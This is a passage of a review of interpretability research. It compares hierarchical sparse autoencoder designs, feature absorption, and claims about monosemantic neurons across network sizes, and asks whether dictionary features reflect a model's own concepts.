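Grandien and colleagues compared these four designs with a standard TopK SAE and with EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to different groups of latents. They trained all six on activations from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions; DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone; and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Each dictionary had about 6,100 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP. Level 1 contains the latents without parents.

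| SAE | Latents in the graph | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 2,120 | 161 | 1,880 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 139 | 833 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 84 | 926 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 371 | 1,823 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 5,776 | 0 |

About a third of the standard SAE's latents entered the graph, and they scored well on specificity and on the similarity of siblings. But only 80 latents reached a third level, so even a chain as short as animal, dog and beagle would be rare. The H-SAE's design allows only two levels.

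Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity produced a deeper hierarchy, with 1,147 latents at the third level or below. It also had the most latents at these depths on DINOv2 (315) and Gemma 4 (588). However, specificity rose clearly only from the first level to the second. Many of the latents were also near-duplicates. For about 1,700 of them on CLIP, more than half of the pictures that activated either the latent or its nearest sibling activated both. Two latents that fire on nearly the same photographs of dogs don't distinguish breeds, so the number of levels overstates how finely this SAE distinguishes concepts.

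The other Matryoshka SAE learned mostly broad latents, and its children were about as likely to be broader than their parents as narrower. Matching pursuit gave the most accurate reconstructions, leaving 6 per cent of the variation in CLIP's activations unexplained, compared with 11 per cent for the standard SAE. But its similar latents fired together so rarely that the graph was empty, so good reconstruction doesn't require anything like a hierarchy.

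H-SAE's child latents fire only when their parents do, but on images they rarely had a clear meaning. Their specificity was close to that of randomly chosen images, and nearly all were less specific than their parents. One parent responded to living rooms and kitchens, but its children had no clear connection to either. Muchane and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from the text activations of Gemma 2 2B. They found, for example, a marriage latent with children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself, and a Bay Area latent with a child for Stanford.

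The two results don't directly conflict, because Muchane and colleagues used text and up to about 16,000 general latents, while the image test used 361. But their evidence that H-SAE learns a hierarchy of meanings consists mainly of examples, few of which are taxonomic. Divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is related to the Bay Area by location. A latent for airports had one child for American airports and another for the word "airport" itself, and only the first fits a taxonomy.

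### Angels, eggs and billiard tables

Even the hierarchies that make sense can differ from human ones. In the SAE with nested sparsity on CLIP, a general bird latent had children for many kinds of bird, and also one for angels. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to wings and feathers, which are among the properties Rosch and colleagues used to explain why people have a category for birds. People presumably exclude angels because of what they know about them, as Murphy and Medin's theory would predict. A chicken latent had children for hens and roosters, which are kinds of chicken, but also for eggs, which chickens lay.

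Another latent, "pool", covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, with billiards split further into two. These look very different, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions, in which they share a word. English speakers use "pool" for both billiards and swimming pools without thinking of them as two kinds of one thing. A score based on CLIP's embeddings might not reveal the problem, because the embeddings place the pictures close together.

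Some groups had no explanation. An automatic method labeled one parent latent "asheville", though the latent responded mainly to birds flying against an open sky. Its children included latents for the moon and for plants. Grandien and colleagues attribute most of the difficulties to the training of the SAEs, because the graphs were similar across CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. But the pool example shows that the model also matters, and averages over thousands of latents can hide such cases.

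### Soft absorption

Ordinary absorption silences a parent latent on some of its cases. Grandien and colleagues describe a softer form in which the parent still fires but becomes weaker as the child becomes stronger. Suppose the activation for a picture of a dog is $\mathbf{a} + s\,\mathbf{d}$, where $s$ measures how clearly the picture shows a dog. The dog latent has absorbed a fraction $\delta$ of the animal direction, so it points along $\mathbf{d}+\delta\mathbf{a}$. Rebuilding the $s\,\mathbf{d}$ part also supplies $\delta s$ of the animal direction, which leaves the animal latent to supply only

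$$1 - \delta s$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the animal latent's activation is 0.8 when $s$ is 0.4, 0.5 when $s$ is 1, and 0.2 when $s$ is 1.6. At $s = 2$ the activation is 0, and the absorption is no longer soft. A researcher who used the latent's activation to measure typicality would conclude that the clearest dogs were the least typical animals.

The correlation between parent and child activations, the last score in the table of requirements, can detect this. The average correlation was above zero for every SAE that produced a graph on CLIP, but each of them also had many parents with negative correlations. Both Matryoshka designs generally did better than the standard SAE at keeping parents and children active together, but neither eliminated the soft form.

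A weak positive correlation is harder to interpret, because the two activations can fail to rise together even without absorption. If $\delta$ is 0 in the example, which means no absorption, the animal latent stays at 1 however clearly the picture shows a dog. Grandien and colleagues also point out that a child can reasonably be more active than its parent. For example, a picture may clearly show an egg without showing whether it came from a chicken. They therefore apply these requirements to averages over many pictures instead of to each one.

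### Trees and graphs for language models

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE gives each latent below the top level a single parent and lets it fire only when that parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must reconstruct the activations without the lower ones. During training, the method periodically reassigns children that never fire to parents that fire more often or leave larger errors.

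To check that a parent and child latent are related in meaning as well as in timing, Cao and colleagues train a linear probe to detect when the child fires. They accept the pair if both latents' directions are among the five in the dictionary that best match the probe's direction. On GPT-2 small, more of Tree SAE's pairs passed than those of a standard, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAE. The test favours Tree SAE, because its training already pushes parents and children to reconstruct the child's concept together. Tree SAE also left many more latents unused than the other designs.

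A tree can't represent a category with two parents, such as pet dogs, which belong under both pets and dogs. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a graph SAE that can give a latent no parents, one parent or several. It tests each possible set of parents as a whole. The parents must usually all be active when the child is, their combined contribution must resemble the child's, and adding the child must improve the reconstruction. The method then uses the graph to retrain the dictionary, moves absorbed directions back from children to parents, and rebuilds the graph until it changes little.

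On artificial data with 24 features, the graph SAE found the correct parents for all 24. An earlier tree-building SAE by Luo and colleagues (2026) found them for 10, and Tree SAE found them for 8. But in these data a child feature could be active only when all its parents were, which is close to the pattern the graph SAE is designed to detect.

Shen and colleagues then tested the designs on Gemma 2 2B. A relation between latents counted only if it held on new text, the child latent added information beyond its parents, and a language model judged the relation sensible from descriptions of the latents.

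| SAE | Absorption score (lower is better) | Single-parent relations judged sensible (%) | Relations meeting all three conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph SAE | 9.2 | 76.9 | 69.6 |
| Luo and colleagues' trees | 10.2 | 56.9 | 51.1 |
| Standard, graph built afterwards | 51.4 | 69.1 | 40.6 |
| Matryoshka, graph built afterwards | 12.7 | 30.4 | 25.4 |
| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 23.3 | 18.8 |

Tree SAE had the least absorption, but the language model rated its relations the worst. The standard SAE had by far the most absorption, yet its single-parent relations were rated as sensible more often than those of any other design except the graph SAE. Preventing absorption is evidently not enough to produce sensible levels. The ranking of the designs is less certain, because Cao and colleagues and Shen and colleagues each found their own design best on tests that resembled its training, and Shen and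 colleagues used a language model in place of human judges.

Even in the graph SAE, 65 per cent of the 30,720 latents had neither parents nor children. About a quarter of those with a parent had more than one. Shen and colleagues describe a latent for people who appeal against a court's decision. One of its three parents responds to appellate language, another to words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and the third to the parties in a lawsuit. The child fired on 484 occasions and all three parents fired together on 448, with 442 occasions in common, so the child is almost exactly the overlap of its parents. Such overlaps have no single place in a taxonomy. Some, such as the overlap of "pet" and "dog", are familiar human categories, but many are not.

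### The species tree and ImageNet

Researchers can also compare latents directly with a human-made taxonomy. Pach and colleagues did this with iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs sorted by species. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, basing these sizes on the number of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. For each latent, they took the 16 pictures that activated it most and found the narrowest biological group that each pair of pictures shared. In this taxonomy, a kingdom, such as animals, has depth 1 and a family has depth 5.

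| Latents | Intended rank | Depth of that rank | Average measured depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | Kingdom | 1 | 3.33 |
| Next 13 | Phylum | 2 | 2.92 |
| Next 53 | Class | 3 | 3.85 |
| Next 290 | Order | 4 | 3.86 |
| Last 1,177 | Family | 5 | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues took the rise in depth as a sign that the SAE's hierarchy can be aligned with the human one, but the rise is small and uneven. The last group is only 0.7 levels deeper than the first, whereas a perfect match would make it about four levels deeper. The second group is broader than the first, though the first group's average is unreliable because it includes only three latents. The method may also make general latents look too narrow. If a latent fired for every animal but most strongly for birds, its top 16 pictures would place it at the level of birds.

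Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on each of DINOv2's 40 layers and compared the latents with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which come from WordNet. For each latent, they took all the categories that activate it, not just its top pictures, and found the smallest WordNet category that includes them all. They then measured coverage, the share of that category's members that activate the latent, and height, the average number of steps up the tree from those activating members to the category.

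At layer 24, most latents fired either for a single ImageNet category or for many unrelated ones. One exception fired for seven kinds of bird, only 12 per cent of those in ImageNet. At layer 36, 90 latents covered a broader category completely, including sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships. According to the paper's discussion, alignment was stronger in the early layers, but the paper's results point to the later ones. These 90 latents are good evidence that DINOv2, which learned without labels, makes some of the same groupings as people. But each SAE had 12,288 latents, so 90 is less than 1 per cent, and small categories are the easiest to cover completely.

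The toy world of eight kinds, from beagles to floor lamps, shows two weaknesses of the measure. A latent that fires for beagles and poodles covers "dog" completely. If it also fires for one stray kind, armchairs, the smallest category that includes all three is the whole world, and coverage falls from 1 to ⅜. Absorption creates the opposite problem. If an animal latent stops firing for both kinds of dog, it fires only for Siamese and Persian cats. The measure then places it too low in the tree, at "cat", with perfect coverage, even though its direction still represents animals in general.

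### Where the basic level lies in these trees

Both hierarchies differ from the everyday taxonomy that Rosch and colleagues studied. Birds are a biological class, at depth 3 in the iNaturalist test. Dogs are a species within a family, below the deepest rank that Pach and colleagues used to size their dictionaries. American students treated birds, dogs and trees as basic categories. But trees don't form a biological group, because many plant families include both trees and smaller plants. A latent for trees would therefore match the species hierarchy poorly, even if it matched the basic human category perfectly.

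Basic-level categories, such as "dog" and "chair", are not at a fixed height in WordNet. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) reports 308 of them, chosen from the 1,860 nodes in ImageNet's tree with some disagreements settled by hand, and they were spread over several heights. The average height of a set of latents therefore can't show whether they favour the basic level.

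A search of preprints turned up no study that places SAE latents relative to the human basic level. The nearest is by Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, who used the human categories and typicality ratings that Shani and colleagues had collected. They asked whether the sets of latents active on different words reflect human concepts better than the model's own embeddings and activations do. If $S(w)$ is the set of latents that fire on the word $w$, the similarity of two words is the share of latents they have in common:

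$$\frac{|S(w)\cap S(w')|}{|S(w)\cup S(w')|}$$

They clustered the words by this measure and compared the clusters with the human categories. In their main test, on the small language model Gemma 3 270M, the best agreement was lower than with the model's ordinary embeddings. The measure also failed to capture typicality. The overlap with "bird" should be largest for the most typical birds, but for most categories the correlation between overlap and human typicality ratings was close to zero, possibly because the measure ignores how strongly a latent fires. A bird latent counts equally for a robin and a penguin even if it barely responds to one of them.

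Bolik and colleagues also tested how latents respond to more specific descriptions. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" should also fire on the same word in "yellow shovel", perhaps along with others. They tested 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each and found that some of the original latents dropped out, more than the small change in meaning for people would suggest. The test is relevant to hierarchies because yellow shovels are a subcategory of shovels. But it only adds properties to a noun, so it can't show whether "shovel" has a better latent than "tool".

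Researchers could test for a basic-level preference by combining existing methods. They could use Olson and colleagues' coverage measure to check whether any latent matches each of the 308 basic categories in ImageNet, and each category directly above and below them. They would have to compare categories that are similarly common and have similar numbers of members, since both affect how easily a category gets its own latent. They would also have to repeat the test with dictionaries of many sizes, because a dictionary of about 300 latents might match the basic level simply because the numbers are similar. If basic categories had matching latents more often than their neighbours at every size, the choice of dictionary would be unlikely to explain the preference.

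## What single neurons cover, and how network size changes it

Neurons avoid the problem of dictionary size, because developers fix their number before training and researchers don't need to train a second model to find them. If single neurons matched human categories, researchers could read a model's levels directly. In 2023 this looked hopeless. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI that year found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. By October 2026, Cammarata's estimate for a modern language model was about 90 per cent. Better models and tools explain part of the increase, but the figure also depends on how broad a category can count as a concept.

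### One car neuron or many

Cammarata trained improved versions of the image network Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has neurons for specific cars. Rosch and colleagues counted "car" as a basic category, so in their terms the neurons move from the basic to the subordinate level as the network grows. This fits Saxe and colleagues' theory, in which a network with too few hidden neurons keeps the broad distinctions and drops the fine ones. A network of the right size will therefore match people on cars. This is weak evidence of a shared basic level, because any series of networks that goes from coarse to fine categories would match people at some point.

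Network size is probably not the only influence on how specific a neuron is. ImageNet has labels for about 120 breeds of dog and far fewer kinds of car, so a beagle neuron is more useful than a limousine neuron for a network trained on those labels. One network could have subordinate-level neurons for dogs and basic-level neurons for cars, much as a birdwatcher uses more specific names for birds than for dogs.

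Under the superposition hypothesis, a network with too few neurons should mix unrelated things in single neurons. A Chinese-language report by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata tested this by cutting one early layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. Signals can't bypass this layer, so all the information the network used had to pass through the ten neurons. All ten had clear meanings, but each covered more than a neuron in the original layer. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others handled round shapes.

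This result counts against the idea that any shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixtures, but it is not a strong test of superposition. Curves at different angles belong to an obvious broader category, so merging them loses little information. The features in Elhage and colleagues' toy network had nothing in common, so no broader category covered them. Superposition also requires sparse features, but curves and round shapes occur in almost every photograph.

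### What counts as one job

The best-known polysemantic neuron also has several unrelated functions if researchers describe it by the objects in the pictures, but only one if they describe it by shape. This Inception v1 neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. According to 高, Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces push its activation the other way. A category based on V shapes has no place in a taxonomy of animals or vehicles.

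For language models, Cammarata counts jobs separately for each "pole" of a neuron, meaning its positive or its negative activations. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Fewer whole neurons would have just one main job. If the two poles were independent, each pole would have one main job in only 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and in many of those neurons the two jobs would differ.

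Cammarata says the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to steam engines, other technologies of the period and stories of other voyages. With a high threshold it is a *Titanic* neuron, and with a low one it covers something like "ships and the steam age". In the samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. But ignoring weak activations may leave out atypical members, such as penguins in a bird category, and those are where a neuron's category is most likely to differ from the human one.

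The number of concepts a neuron covers depends at least as much on the level of description as on the threshold. If a neuron in the toy world of eight kinds fires for exactly two of them, the count depends on which categories the researcher uses to describe those two.

| The neuron fires for | Jobs by kind | Jobs by basic category | Jobs by superordinate category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagles and poodles | 2 | 1 | 1 |
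| Beagles and Siamese cats | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Beagles and armchairs | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Broader descriptions also make it easier for a meaningless neuron to pass. If a neuron fired for beagles and one other kind picked at random from the remaining seven, it would count as having a single job 14 per cent of the time by basic category and 43 per cent of the time by superordinate category. A figure such as 90 per cent is therefore informative only when compared with the score random mixtures would get under the same rules. Passing also doesn't show whether a neuron responds to beagles, dogs or animals in general, since each of these counts as one job.

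Tigges and colleagues accept that the label "monosemantic" can depend on what counts as a single concept. They cite Murphy and Medin, who objected to explaining concepts by resemblance because any two things have unlimited attributes in common. Cammarata, who worked with Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the exact number of concepts matters little compared with why things share a neuron.

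### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern, extends to related patterns during training, and then extends from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 高's example from vision, a neuron might begin with fields of yellow rapeseed and extend to other yellow things, then round things, dogs standing in flower fields, and finally broccoli.

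These chains mix different types of links, so they are not taxonomic. Spelling connects "iy" to "diy", and meaning connects "diy" to "do it yourself", but nothing directly connects "iy" to "do it yourself". In a taxonomy, every link is of the same type (a beagle is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal), so the first item is also a kind of the last. The chain is more like Hampton's example of a car seat, which people accept as a chair but not as furniture.

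Such a neuron would fail on a measure of coverage, because the smallest WordNet category that includes rapeseed, dogs and broccoli is extremely broad and the neuron fires for only a tiny part of it. Coverage also can't show why a neuron fires for a particular set of things. Rapeseed and broccoli belong to the same botanical genus, so a researcher who saw only those two might conclude that the neuron detects brassicas.

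The linguist George Lakoff describes comparable human categories in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987). He calls a category radial if it has a central case and extensions that speakers can't derive from a general rule. The central kind of mother gives birth to a child and raises it. A stepmother only raises the child, and a birth mother whose child was adopted only gives birth to it. The book's title refers to a noun class in Dyirbal, an Australian language. In Lakoff's account, a myth in which the sun is a woman links women to the sun, heat links the sun to fire, and harm links fire to other dangerous things. A chain of associations can thus form a good category. The comparison is only an analogy, though, because Dyirbal speakers learn the extensions from one another as conventions, whereas a neuron's extensions come from whatever lowered the network's error.

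A researcher can also easily invent a chain after the fact, since enough steps could connect unrelated concepts such as plums and lawnmowers. Training gives better evidence, because a researcher can check whether the intermediate cases appeared before the distant ones. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow this way and says the pattern held wherever they looked. If "do it yourself" had appeared before "diy", the explanation would have failed for that neuron.

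### Describing neurons by what they do

Another way to decide whether a neuron's functions belong together is to look at its place in a computation. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3 per cent and the bottom 3 per cent of its activations.

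Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its firings into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had one mode, or one that had far more effect than the others. One exception is a neuron that responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

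These results are good, but comparison with random text is a poor test of whether a description is at the right level. Suppose a neuron fires only on beagles, half the test passages mention beagles, and the rest are random. If 1 per cent of the random passages mention a dog and 5 per cent mention an animal, a judge will be right 99.5 per cent of the time using the description "dogs" and 97.5 per cent using "animals". Both descriptions would pass even though they are too broad. If the other half of the passages were about poodles, accuracy would fall to 50 per cent with either description. The 1976 speed test had the same weakness because it used easy false names.

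Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running total from which the model makes its prediction. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely (John the Ripper and John the evangelist). An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention "John".

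The neuron's output therefore suggests a single function behind the apparent mixture, but again not a taxonomic category. "Things followed by the word John" has no superordinate or subordinate level in any ordinary sense. Cammarata found something similar in the *Titanic* neuron, whose apparently unrelated firings often came just before the word "boat". Because a language model is trained to predict the next word, such categories may be as useful to it as "dog".

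Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. A single neuron may therefore be too small a unit for some concepts. If knowledge about beagles is spread over neurons for dogs, hunting and pets, no neuron needs to cover all beagles and nothing else, even in a model that knows a great deal about them. Individual neurons can still be useful, for example for detecting harmful text, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

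### How few neurons a task needs

Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons a model needs for one task, choosing the right verb after a singular or plural noun, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice. On 40 new pairs, they kept only the highest-ranked neurons and set all the others to their average activations. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, the score is

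$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{chosen neurons kept}) - m(\text{none kept})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{none kept})}$$

A score of 1 means the chosen neurons preserve the whole preference. About 200 neurons scored close to 1, and averaging out just those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many latents. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used MLP block outputs, where the network has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times as large.

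A circuit's small size doesn't tell us how broad a concept each of its neurons covers. One test used the distinction between singular and plural, which cuts across every everyday taxonomy because it groups "beagles" with "chairs" and separates both from "beagle". In another, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. But cities and states are nested by location, since a city is part of a state rather than a kind of state.

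### Larger models use more neurons for each word

inneratom-ai asked whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found in one model holds across sizes. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each, it measured how many of the most active neurons had to stay on for the prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent.

| Family | Weights in the smallest and largest models | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
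|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers bear on whether language models grow as Cammarata's image networks did. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which has 36 times as many neurons. If a larger network only replaced each broad neuron with several narrow ones, the share would have fallen to about 1 per cent, because a sentence about a beagle would activate the beagle neuron instead of the dog neuron and the number of neurons needed would stay the same. Most of the extra neurons must therefore do something other than divide old categories, such as representing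 additional properties of the same word. The comparison is rough, because larger models have more layers for each token to pass through. They also make smaller errors, so the same percentage rise in error is a stricter limit.

In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons look unusually selective when researchers measure them only on the tokens the model sends to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. A neuron that receives only words about animals can look like a dog neuron even if it would also fire for wheelbarrows. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. A planned follow-up will test the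 90 per cent figure by labelling neurons.

Other critics doubt how much follows from readable neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's claim. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate could be right even if 90 per cent of poles have one main job, because a list of what each neuron detects doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

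testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the results of both Goodfire pieces interesting but returns to the original purpose of such research, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. This is a problem for claims about levels too. A neuron that fires only for dogs in ordinary text might also fire for some strange input that the test text never contained, and the label "dog" would then be wrong in exactly the situation that worries safety researchers.

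### Finer networks and finer dictionaries

Larger networks can have narrower neurons, and larger dictionaries have narrower latents through feature splitting, but only the change in neurons could reflect a change in what the model can distinguish. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same model, GPT-2 small, so any change in level came from their choice of dictionary size. Cammarata trained a separate model at each network size.

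Researchers can use a network's answers to check whether a broad neuron reflects a real limit on what the network can distinguish. If a small network with a single car neuron also confuses limousines with jeeps, the limit is real. If it tells them apart, it must do so with a combination of neurons, perhaps one for cars and another for long shapes, so its finest categories are narrower than what any single neuron covers. Checking answers in this way can't justify one dictionary size over another, because the model gives the same answers whichever dictionary a researcher trains.

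Neurons may also preserve general categories better than dictionary features do. Ordinary training usually has no equivalent of the sparsity penalty that causes absorption, so a large network can keep a general car neuron active alongside its specific ones. Dictionaries are also sometimes coarser than the networks they describe. 高 reports that in Cammarata's comparison, the SAE features responded to a range of inputs several times as broad as the range for the original neurons.

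Developers choose a network's size for reasons of cost and ability, and users then depend on the result. An auditor who finds a dog neuron in a small image network may have to look for dozens of breed neurons in its larger successor, even if both networks recognise dogs equally well.

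## Whether the features found are the model's own concepts

A dog neuron, or a dictionary with a dog latent below an animal latent, shows that a model's activations contain information about dogs, but not that later layers use a category of dogs in their computation. A post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations give the shortest description of the activations, while features of the model give the simplest description of the whole computation, with as few connections as possible between features.

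The features found in a network's activations can differ from the model's own concepts, because activations carry over patterns from the input that the model never uses. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on one complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. The curve will still appear in the activations. Similarly, photographs of dogs resemble one another before any network processes them, so a cluster of dog activations could come from that resemblance alone.

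### A thousand animals from fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, uses an imaginary network that draws animals on request to illustrate the problem. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw whatever the numbers describe, without needing the category "giraffe". Bushnaq expects that an SAE trained on these later layers would still find latents for giraffes and elephants, and for fat giraffes if the dictionary were larger.

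An SAE's sparsity penalty can favor a single elephant latent even when the network represents an elephant as a combination of attributes. Suppose a network draws animals from fifty attributes whose directions are perpendicular. If the attribute and elephant directions all have length one, and the elephant direction contains an equal amount of each attribute, that amount is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. Reconstructing an elephant then takes fifty attribute latents with a summed activation of about 7.1, or one elephant latent with an activation of 1. An SAE designed to find hierarchies might also add latents for mammals and birds, since animals with similar attributes lie close together, and the result would look like a taxonomy. But if someone set the fifty attribute values to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one even if it had never seen a unicorn in training, which a network that worked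 from a list of known animals could not do.

In Bushnaq's other version, a language model uses both kinds of feature. Some of its circuits (parts that each do one job) look up facts about elephants. Others use furriness to work out whether an animal might trouble someone with allergies, or use the same size direction for animals, houses and economies. A dictionary with all 1,050 directions might seem to solve the problem, but the animals and the attributes each account for the whole activation. If $\mathbf{f}_i$ are the animal directions, $\mathbf{g}_j$ the attribute directions, and $c_i$ and $s_j$ their strengths, then

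$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} s_j\,\mathbf{g}_j$$

Using both sums at full strength would rebuild $2\mathbf{x}$. The dictionary could use half of each:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{c_i}{2}\,\mathbf{f}_i + \sum_{j=1}^{50} \frac{s_j}{2}\,\mathbf{g}_j$$

The elephant latent would then have an activation of ½ where the model's own elephant circuit reads 1. The rest of that circuit's input would seem to come from the fifty attribute latents, and a circuit that reads only size would seem to depend on a thousand animal latents. The dictionary would have the right directions but the wrong activation strengths. The sparsity penalty would also discourage this mixture, because its activations for an elephant sum to about 4, compared with 1 for the elephant latent alone. Bushnaq suggests finding the circuits first and inferring the features from the directions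 they read.

Critics of the example questioned whether such a model has a concept of an elephant. If an elephant is only a sum of attributes, they argued, the attributes are the basic units and a dictionary should learn those. The model couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. Newgas agreed that it "has no fundamental notion of an elephant" and suggested a test in which the model is trained further on a new property of animals, such as the Scrabble score of their names. An old circuit for the fact that elephants fear mice would still respond to the combination of grey, big and mammal, while new circuits would respond to a combination that includes the Scrabble score. In a model with a separate elephant direction, both old and new circuits would use that direction.

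Bushnaq replied that a separate elephant direction could also shift during further training. The example also doesn't require animals to be pure sums of attributes. If half the dimensions held attributes and the other half held an arbitrary label for each animal, the dictionary would still have trouble. The argument about dictionaries therefore still seems to hold, but whether a model that has only the attributes has the concept remains open.

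Another objection is that a language model does many different things but only a few at a time. Most text isn't about animals, so the attributes are sparse too. A dictionary of limited size may not have room for a thousand animals alongside everything else, and might learn the fifty attributes instead. This makes the problem less likely in small dictionaries, but a dictionary with millions of latents has plenty of room for individual animals.

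### Tests on untrained networks

Researchers can check how much of a result comes from the data or the tool by repeating the analysis on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on each model and on versions with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, a larger language model wrote descriptions, then used them to judge which highlighted words activated the latent.

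In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored relatively low. Scores also fell almost to chance when each occurrence of a word entered the model as a new random vector, which shows that the method can produce low scores.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between random and trained networks that these scores don't reflect. Latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "papers", at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, and some still had accurate descriptions. The researchers therefore accept that SAEs may find things a model has learned, but argue that a good average score can't show that they have.

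A count of basic-level latents may not show that a network has learned basic-level concepts. Basic-level names are common words, and an untrained network could easily yield a latent for the word "dog". A latent that fires on "beagle", "poodle" and "labrador" alike would be better evidence. Researchers should still check whether a similar latent appears in a random network that keeps the trained word embeddings, because those embeddings may already group the breeds together.

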